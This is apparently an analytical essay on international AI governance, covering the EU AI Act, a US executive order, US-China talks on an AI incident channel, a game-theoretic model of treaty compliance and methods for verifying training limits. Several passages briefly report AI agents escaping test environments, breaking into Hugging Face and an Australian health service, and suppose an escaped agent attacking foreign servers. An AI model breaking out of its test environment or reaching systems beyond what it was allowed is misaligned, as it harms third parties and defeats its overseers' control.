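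States that join the convention must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess the risks of AI systems, give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Each state decides how to meet these obligations. The parties meet to discuss one another's reports, but the convention provides for no inspectors, court or fines.

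Several features limit its effect on frontier AI:

- **National security.** A state doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law. National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
- **Research.** The convention mostly does not apply to systems that are still in development. There is an exception for tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
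- **Private companies.** States must apply the treaty's rules to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a state may apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures" that it chooses itself.

The last provision was a compromise with the United States and other countries that wanted the treaty to cover mainly the public sector. As a result, the treaty is most flexible about private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. The research exception is also a problem, because a model can be dangerous before its release. OpenAI was still evaluating its models when they broke into Hugging Face, and lawyers could argue about whether the exception covers a test like that.

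The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. A year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it. The EU planned to carry out the convention's obligations through the AI Act, which already applies to private companies, so ratification would change little for developers there. It would change more in the United States, but two thirds of the Senate would have to agree, and the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI. For now, the convention is useful mainly because it gives countries without AI laws an agreed set of principles to start from.

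### What European law demands

The EU's AI Act is the strictest law on frontier models in any Western market. Since August 2, 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to document how the model works, give information to businesses that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. These rules apply wherever the company is based, and a developer outside the EU must generally appoint a representative inside it.

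The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, and the European Commission can change that threshold without a new law. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must then test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

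The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Under the Act's timetable, it could also fine companies from August 2, 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU therefore has three of a regulator's four powers over models sold there. It sets rules, inspects and punishes, but does not license general-purpose models before release.

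Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice that Bengio helped to draft. As Stelling and colleagues noted, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. Mistral, which had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, signed the code in 2025, so it would have to give the office a framework for any model above the threshold. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but both must still obey the Act.

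California, where most leading American developers are based, has also made safety frameworks compulsory. Under SB 53, in effect since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. The fines make companies' promises enforceable, but they also give companies a reason to promise less, since it is hard to prove that a company violated a commitment worded as "we may consider". Anthropic has published a separate document for the California law, but Stelling and colleagues assessed its older voluntary policy because the older policy was more comprehensive.

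The rules on revisions have a similar weakness. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification. Zhu argues that lawmakers asked for the wrong thing, because outsiders first need a complete list of what changed, and a justification explains only why. Requiring that list would cost companies almost nothing.

### The American offer of a review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, choosing a voluntary approach without licensing. According to The Next Web, an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the White House abandoned it in May after an internal dispute.

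The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that starts with developing classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

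The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), said the order was the first time the administration had engaged directly with evaluating frontier models before their release. A month of access could let hospitals and banks fix flaws before criminals find them with the same model. The NSA also knows more about hacking than most civilian testers do.

The order has gaps, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review may miss important models if major developers decline to take part or the government defines "covered" too narrowly, and that 30 days may be too short. The threshold concerns only hacking, so the ability to help people make biological weapons would not make a model covered. Tanner and colleagues observed that the only stated purpose of agencies' 30 days of access is to decide whether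 a model is covered. The order gave only a consulting role to the standards agency that houses the American AI safety institute, which already has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

For other countries, the secrecy of the tests is the biggest drawback. A minister in Kenya or Brazil has no right to learn whether the NSA tested a model that their country's banks use, or what it found, whereas the EU can at least demand answers itself.

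Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration made Anthropic suspend two frontier models, showing that it did not always need a company's consent. Developers that are hesitant to join the voluntary review will have noticed this. The government can evidently stop a model when it wants to, but it has not published rules that would let companies or allied governments predict when it will.

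### Whether large markets regulate the world

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread without a treaty. A global company often finds it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to make a different product for each market. When the EU required phones to have a common charging port, for example, Apple changed its new iPhones worldwide. If AI companies respond to EU rules the same way, the EU could do much of a global regulator's job without anyone else's agreement.

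This is partly true of AI. Training a frontier model costs so much that a company won't train a separate one for Europe. If it tests the model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the Commission, it can use the results in every other market, and a fix it makes during training applies to all users. Other governments may also copy the law. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, includes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of compute.

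After training, however, a company can treat each market differently. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones for months, citing EU competition rules, and in 2024 Meta withheld some of its image-reading models from Europe because it considered the regulations unpredictable. A company can also add a filter for European customers and leave it out elsewhere. The charging port is a poor comparison because factories benefit from making one kind of phone, while software companies can change a setting by country at little cost.

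Some models may also escape European law, for example if a company uses a powerful system only for its own research and never sells it in Europe. If a company publishes its model's weights online but has no staff or assets in Europe, the Commission will find it hard to collect a fine. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's chatbot, but people could still download the company's models from other websites. China has strict rules, including security assessments and registration for many public chatbots, but they apply to services offered to people in China and focus heavily on political content.

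The EU can also relax its rules under pressure from industry and allies, as its delay of the requirements for high-risk systems suggests. A treaty would be harder to weaken because other parties would have a say. Countries that had no vote on the AI Act may also resent following it, and the EU answers to European voters, who have no particular reason to care whether a model is safe when used in Swahili.

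Large markets probably influence what frontier developers test and document worldwide much more than what they release outside those markets. The country where a developer is based has far more control. The EU can keep a model out of Europe, but in June 2026 the American government took two models away from users everywhere, including in Europe.

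## What the United States and China have agreed

The American government could take two models offline worldwide in June 2026 because their developer, Anthropic, is an American company. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has this power over developers based in the other's country. Together, the two governments have authority over nearly every frontier developer, and their countries host about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI supercomputers. A guardrail that both governments accepted would cover most frontier AI even if no other country joined. If only one accepted it, the guardrail would leave out a large part of the industry and might not last.

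If a rule required three months of safety tests before every release and only American companies followed it, Chinese developers would gain three months on them. American officials who expected this would oppose the rule even if they thought the tests worthwhile, and Chinese officials have the same reason to oppose binding only their own companies. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that stricter regulation of frontier AI would need cooperation between the two countries. Amodei also wants to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power, and many American officials hold both views.

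### Two small steps under Biden

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology companies. The officials issued no joint statement, and the two governments had not announced a second round when Biden left office.

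At a meeting in Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on one sentence, which affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts laid the groundwork. Brookings ran those talks with Tsinghua University, so it has an interest in crediting them, but the claim is plausible. Such talks, which diplomats call Track II, let people test an idea before any government has to endorse it.

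The sentence required no change in US policy, because the United States had made the same rule for its own forces in 2022. Getting the commitment was still progress, because the United States had asked China for a similar one earlier in 2024. Neither government offered the other a way to verify that it was keeping the commitment.

### From Beijing to New York

During Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other private actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026). This was a sensible place to start, since neither government wants a terrorist group to have a frontier model. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* weighed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for talks, while Fudan University (2026)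 saw AI moving into a more pragmatic framework and thought the long-term prospects for cooperation were good.

Bessent also said that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI. Two months later, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Each public therefore heard that the other country was negotiating from weakness, which makes concessions harder to explain at home.

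On September 20, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events. Bessent described the idea as a communication channel, nothing like a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

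China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). One practical advantage of this arrangement is that the trade negotiators had already held seven rounds of talks and know one another. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks. The officials in charge also don't test frontier models or command armed forces, so they will need help from people who do.

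Four days later Trump met Xi at the White House. That morning Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his administration's name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Hours later Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Both sides had been highly suspicious of talk about AI safety. ChinaTechNews reported that Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and that Chinese state-backed media had called Amodei's warnings fearmongering to help the United States.

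### The two texts of September

Late on September 25, the White House published its account of what the leaders had agreed. China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews quoted the passages on AI, which are three sentences long in each version.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
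| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, but "related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | An agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, but for "AI incidents" |

The texts match closely enough that officials must have worked on the wording together. The main difference is a minor one of terminology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted, but the Chinese government did not use it.

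Both texts commit the governments to very little. The dialogue is for exchanging views, and they agreed to set up the channel later. China's foreign ministry also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, although an AI incident during a military standoff would probably involve both.

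China has since asked for more. Foreign minister Wang Yi said in October the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump rejects global rules, so for now the Chinese government can ask for them without having to accept the limits they would place on it.

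### Who would call whom, and about what

Most public information about the incident channel comes from Bessent, and it leaves out nearly everything an official on duty would need to know. The table draws on Stanciuc's report and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

| Question | What officials had disclosed by mid-November |
|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | A serious one, at the level of a national security event |
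| Whose models does it cover? | Those of the country that sends the alert |
| Who calls whom? | One government alerts the other, but neither has named an office or an official |
| How quickly? | Swiftly, with no deadline |
| What must the sender disclose? | Nothing specific |
| What must the other side do? | Nothing specific |

In Bessent's version, the government whose model has caused trouble would call the other. If an American AI agent escaped during a test and began attacking Chinese servers, Washington would tell Beijing that this was an accident, not a deliberate attack. Such a call could be very valuable. American and Chinese experts in one unofficial dialogue warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government could have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style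 safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

The case is harder if Beijing notices the attack first and wants to ask whether the agent was American, because it isn't clear that the channel is for questions as well as alerts. EconoTimes cited Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Either country could therefore still mistake a technical fault for an attack.

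Two recent incidents show how much depends on the reporting threshold. The breach of Hugging Face in July hit a company based in the United States, not China. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any individual patient's records. Under a strict reading of "national security", Washington would have reported neither incident. Yet both were signs that agents can leave a test environment, which another government with similar models would want to know. A lower threshold would produce more useful warnings, but each would also reveal a weakness in American security to a rival.

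The line also depends on what developers tell their governments. Australia's prime minister disclosed the June intrusion three months after it happened. Trump's June executive order on AI does not oblige companies to report incidents. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, often within hours, though not every AI failure is a cybersecurity incident. Unless American developers have a similar duty, American officials may have nothing to tell China until the press has reported an incident.

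The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union created in 1987, are one model for filling these gaps. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, considers them a possible precedent, provided that the two governments avoid the original's limitations. The centres work around the clock, and much of their traffic has been routine, such as notices of missile launches in an agreed format. Officials who regularly receive ordinary notices will recognise an unusual one. An AI channel could also carry regular notices, for example about minor incidents or large tests that might alarm the other side, but neither government has announced any.

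### What happened in Shenzhen

On November 10, Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject. A week after Bessent spoke, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a separate date for the November round.

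Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Trump told NBC that both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", BigGo Finance reported. The outlet described this as an agreement to establish guardrails, but Trump said only that both leaders thought they were good to have, and without a definition nobody could tell whether either had kept such an agreement. Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

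Bessent described the most specific result the next day. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had an understanding that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments mean it, the understanding would extend the 2024 sentence from nuclear weapons to all large military operations and be the two countries' broadest agreement on AI.

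Bessent's two phrases don't mean the same thing, though. Many warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule about "any" military decision by AI might forbid an AI-controlled version of such a gun, while a rule about "major" actions would allow it. The word "involved" is also vague, since it covers both an officer who studies a proposed strike for an hour and one who approves two hundred in an afternoon by pressing a key. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. For American forces, part of the answer may come from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Trump told officials in June to update within 90 days, according to Tanner and colleagues.

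AsiaOne's account of the interview does not cover the incident channel or testing models before release, both of which Bessent had stressed ten days earlier. Officials may have discussed them in private, but the public record of the Shenzhen summit consists of an undefined phrase from one president and a second-hand report of a military understanding.

The next chance to add to it is the G20 summit in Florida on December 14 and 15, which Trump has said Xi will attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Washington seems to be prioritising such a meeting over the G20's own business, since sources told Patrick (2026), for *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that it had hollowed out the agenda. Trade will limit the leaders' time for AI, because they still have to settle tariff cuts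 on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the future of a tariff truce that expires in January.

### Two groups of countries

While the two governments talk to each other, both are also recruiting other countries. China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Roytburg noted that no major Western democracy was among them. According to the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), where the signing took place, the organisation aims to help developing countries build, govern and benefit from AI. It will be based in Shanghai and is open to all countries, and its principles include respect for sovereignty. The statement calls it the first intergovernmental organisation on AI, though GPAI's members might dispute that description.

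The same statement is stronger on frontier AI than the declaration that the United States endorsed in New Delhi. It calls for leading companies to equip their models with "necessary guardrails" and for clear limits on what AI agents may decide. But these are requests to companies in a chair's summary, and the new organisation's stated aims do not include testing models or inspecting anyone. Its appeal to members is access to technology. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", a complaint about American chip controls that many developing countries share.

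The American group, Pax Silica, focuses on supply chains. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing semiconductors, AI and rare earths. China dominates the supply of rare earths, which are metals used in chips and magnets. According to Tanner and colleagues, ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The State Department is offering grants of $1 million to $50 million for work that includes a system for tracing shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs.

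Both groups focus less on safety than on what their members want more immediately, which is access to AI or a secure supply of parts. They might still make it harder to agree on common guardrails. A country that builds its hospitals' software on Chinese models will tend to adopt Chinese test methods, and one that depends on American chips has to respect American conditions on their use. But the division isn't strict. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, and its president attended the Shanghai conference three weeks later. Countries in the middle can benefit from both sides as long as neither asks them to choose.

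### Chips and export controls

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, and that buying it required a licence.

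Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use. There is a serious case for this, because with fewer chips Chinese developers will take longer to build a model that could do great damage, and a comfortable lead might give American companies time for more careful testing. But nothing obliges those companies to use the time for testing, and they are also racing one another.

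The controls also have a diplomatic downside. Loosening them was one of Xi's main requests in September, but the Americans kept the subject out of the AI talks. This probably made it easier to agree on an incident channel, since negotiators could set aside their biggest disagreement. It also ruled out the most obvious bargain, in which China would accept stricter guardrails in return for better chips. Bessent acknowledged that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own supply. He thinks they are many years behind. If he is wrong, the United States will lose both its leverage and much of its ability to see where China's computing power is.

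On October 16 China's commerce ministry proposed its own restrictions on exporting 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Depending on how officials apply them, the rules could complicate the exchange of testing methods that Bessent wants, because a good test for a dangerous ability reveals something about how to produce that ability.

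### What earlier hotlines achieved

Small agreements like these may build the trust that larger ones need. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make the relationship's stability "more durable and institutionalized". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Alternatively, the channel may let both leaders look responsible without requiring any sacrifice or changing the race. Earlier hotlines between rivals offer some evidence for both views.

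The most famous crisis hotline grew out of slow communication during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages home by telegram, and the ambassador later recalled hoping that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way to the telegraph office. The two governments set up a direct link the next year. According to Lawfare, leaders used it to try to calm several crises, including the Six-Day War of 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship, not to join in. The AI channel is meant for a similar use, giving a quick and believable explanation of something that looks like an attack.

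The United States and the Soviet Union signed a larger agreement, a partial ban on nuclear tests, within two months of agreeing on the hotline, and first limited their long-range missiles in 1972. Little of this can be credited to the hotline, because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had pushed both governments towards the hotline and the later agreements alike. The arms race also continued, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 by the mid-1980s. This history gives little reason to expect an incident channel to slow down AI development.

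A hotline can be worth having even if it doesn't slow a race. *Call me maybe*, a study of hotlines for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, found that how well they work is very uncertain and that nobody has tried using one to end a war fought with weapons of mass destruction. It argued that they are still a good investment because so many lives are at stake. If a hotline had a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping a war that would kill 100 million people, it would save 100,000 lives on average, for the price of some equipment and staff. Nobody knows the real probability, but a hotline costs so little that even a very small chance of success would justify it.

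The study is less encouraging about China, which has repeatedly failed to use its crisis lines. After a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. In 2022 China suspended several military talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Some Chinese officials think crisis lines make it less risky for the United States to keep sending ships and aircraft close to China, and they want it to stay away. Officials may also be slow to answer because no one below the top leadership wants to speak for it.

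This history is a better guide to the AI channel than the Soviet hotline is, and it supports some of the sceptics' case. A hotline is easier to announce than to use, because the caller admits a failure and the person who answers takes responsibility for a reply. In a crisis, that may be enough to keep both sides silent. Unlike an American patrol off the Chinese coast, however, an AI incident could start in either country, and neither government would have wanted it. China therefore has more reason to answer a call about AI than one about a patrol, and it will have more reason to make such calls itself as its own models improve.

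The channel's first year will be easier to judge than its effect on trust. The two governments will have the beginnings of something like the 1987 centres if they agree on a threshold, name the people who will answer and exchange a few test messages. If the public record is still three sentences long at the end of 2027, the sceptics will have been right about this channel, though not necessarily about others.

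## When an agreement on guardrails could hold

The United States and China have little reason to cheat on an incident channel because it requires so little of them. A limit on how developers train or release frontier models would require both countries to give something up, and each would wonder whether the other was complying. An agreement on such a limit can hold only if each government expects to do better by complying than by secretly breaking it.

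### Temptation and fear

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has two standard descriptions of a race like this one. In both, two rivals would be better off if both held back than if both raced. The descriptions differ in what a state would do if it knew its rival would hold back. The table gives each result a score, and a higher score is better.

| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
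|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races and the other holds back | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 3 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both states will therefore want to break a promise to hold back, even if they trust each other completely. The stag hunt is named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to chase a hare. Here a state prefers to hold back as long as its rival does, and it races only because it fears that the rival will. Reassurance can be enough to get both states to hold back in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma something has to make cheating less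 attractive.

Whether frontier AI is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what governments believe about it. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that several American AI leaders had called for a coordinated slowdown. People in a stag hunt behave this way, since they would slow down if the others did. Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". The next day, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, Kratsios told the Security Council that nothing justified a pause and that countries should write their own rules. A government that sees a huge prize and little danger in AI is in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever its rival thinks.

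*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's position with Xi's, and *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. China's stated position is weak evidence of what it would do, because a country that planned to cheat would also have reason to speak in favour of rules.

### How likely detection has to be

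A simple model connects these beliefs to the amount of inspection an agreement needs. Suppose a state has promised to limit the size of its training runs and is considering a secret one. Call its gain from undetected cheating G, the chance that somebody catches it d, and the penalty if they do S. The secret run also adds to the risk of an accident or a loss of control. R is the harm from that added risk that the state expects to suffer itself, whether or not anyone catches it. The state keeps its word when

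(1 − d)G < dS + R

The left side is the gain multiplied by the chance of getting away with it, and the right side is the expected penalty plus the harm to itself. Rearranged, the condition is d > (G − R) / (G + S). The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Case | G | S | R | d must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little fear of the technology | 100 | 50 | 10 | 0.6 |
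| More fear | 100 | 50 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Little fear, larger penalty | 100 | 125 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Fear as large as the gain | 100 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| More fear, but also a larger gain | 200 | 50 | 40 | 0.64 |

When a state expects little harm to itself from cheating, an agreement holds only if inspectors would catch more than six violations in ten. If the state comes to expect four times as much harm, catching four in ten is enough. To get the same result with penalties, the other parties would have to raise the penalty, S, from 50 to 125. That is hard when the cheater is the United States or China, since the worst penalty either is likely to face is that the other stops complying too. Shared evidence of danger can therefore replace part of an inspection system, which is a practical reason to pay for scientific assessments. Once the expected harm, R, is as large as the gain from undetected cheating,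 G, the state has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

Evidence can also make an agreement harder to sustain. A general who reads that AI agents can find thousands of software flaws learns what the country might gain as well as what it might lose. In the last row of the table, the same news that raised R from 10 to 40 has also doubled G, and the agreement needs slightly more inspection than it did at the start. Evidence about loss of control is more helpful than evidence about power, because an agent that escapes from its developer endangers the developer's own country first.

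The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that the rival is complying, although fear that it isn't can ruin a stag hunt. It also assumes that detection comes in time, but catching a state after it has finished training a dangerous AI model may be too late. It omits false alarms, which could destroy an agreement that nobody had broken. A company, a ministry and an army in the same country may each see different gains from cheating. No government can measure R, so two governments could read the same report and estimate it at 10 and 40. Inspection would then have to be strict enough to deter the less worried government, which has more reason to cheat.

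### What inspectors could count

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that states may be unable to make a deal they both want if neither can check on the other. Guterres made a similar point about companies in September 2026, telling reporters that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

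Verification could cover how a developer trained a system, what the system can do and whether anyone tested it properly. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which is separate from the 40-member panel, sets out this scope in a brief that CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises. Inspectors would start with physical things such as data centres, which are much harder to hide than files.

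*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, five of which need no permission from the suspected state: satellite images and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records, and financial intelligence. A satellite can photograph cooling equipment, and an infrared camera can detect the heat from thousands of chips. Customs officers may notice that a region is importing far more chips than its declared data centres need.

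Much depends on the size of the training run, as a rough calculation shows. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training. Training a model with 10^25 calculations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would take about 2,900 of these chips 100 days and draw roughly 4 megawatts, including cooling. An ordinary factory can use that much. A run 100 times larger would need about 290,000 chips over the same 100 days and draw 400 megawatts, as much as several hundred thousand homes.

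Outsiders would therefore probably notice the largest projects but miss small ones. A determined state could make a data centre harder to detect. Wasil and colleagues list methods such as building it underground, pumping its heat into a lake or putting it inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment looks normal.

### What developers could declare and prove

Counting chips doesn't show what a developer did with them, so a state also has to declare its activities and let others check. Wasil and colleagues describe inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. At a data centre, inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with a declared list and look for signs of tampering. The New START treaty is one precedent for such visits. It let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year.

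Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the job into two questions: whether the declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules, and whether there are undeclared ones. Both their report and Harack's describe ways to answer these questions without giving inspectors a copy of the model. In outline, it could work like this:

1. While a data centre is training a model, equipment on its network records a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the code and data. The string reveals nothing about them, but it would not match if the developer later changed anything.
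2. The developer declares what it trained, how, and with how much compute.
3. It sends the encrypted code, data and model to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the files match the earlier commitment and run the agreed tests. Inspectors see only the results, for example that the run stayed below the limit.
5. Power meters and network monitors at the developer's data centre help to show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.

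Each step uses technology that exists in some form, but nobody has built the whole system. It would also have to withstand attacks by the world's best intelligence agencies. If the neutral data centre leaked, a government could lose its most valuable models to its main rival.

Chips could do some of the checking. Many recent AI chips have a feature called confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is working on it and can prove which program the chip ran. Future chips might also report their location or send an alert when someone uses them for a forbidden purpose. Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent in Nvidia's gaming chips of 2021, which slowed down when they detected that someone was using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to leave more chips for gamers. But it accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by 2022 miners had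 found a way around it on the rest. A government with a national laboratory has more resources than hobbyists seeking a modest profit, so it could probably get around stronger limits.

### How ready the methods are

Researchers disagree about how soon these methods could be ready. Harack and colleagues expect that redesigning chips would take several years, because factories would have to make the new chips and owners would have to replace their old ones. They think separate devices attached to networks might take only months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that states will be able to get around both kinds of technology until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems, including how to work out from network traffic what a group of chips was doing. They consider whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff much closer to ready,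 but can't say how well these would work against a state that picked loyal people and threatened the rest.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who lives at a data centre can see that someone has added 5,000 servers without needing a special chip to detect it. The difficulty is political, because the inspector will see other things too.

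Harack's group rated different kinds of agreement by how well states could verify them, both now and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | If states began in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
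| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These ratings rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as rapid improvement in training methods. They also assume that governments make the effort, which they mostly haven't. The table is discouraging for the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen, which falls in the category that is hardest to verify.

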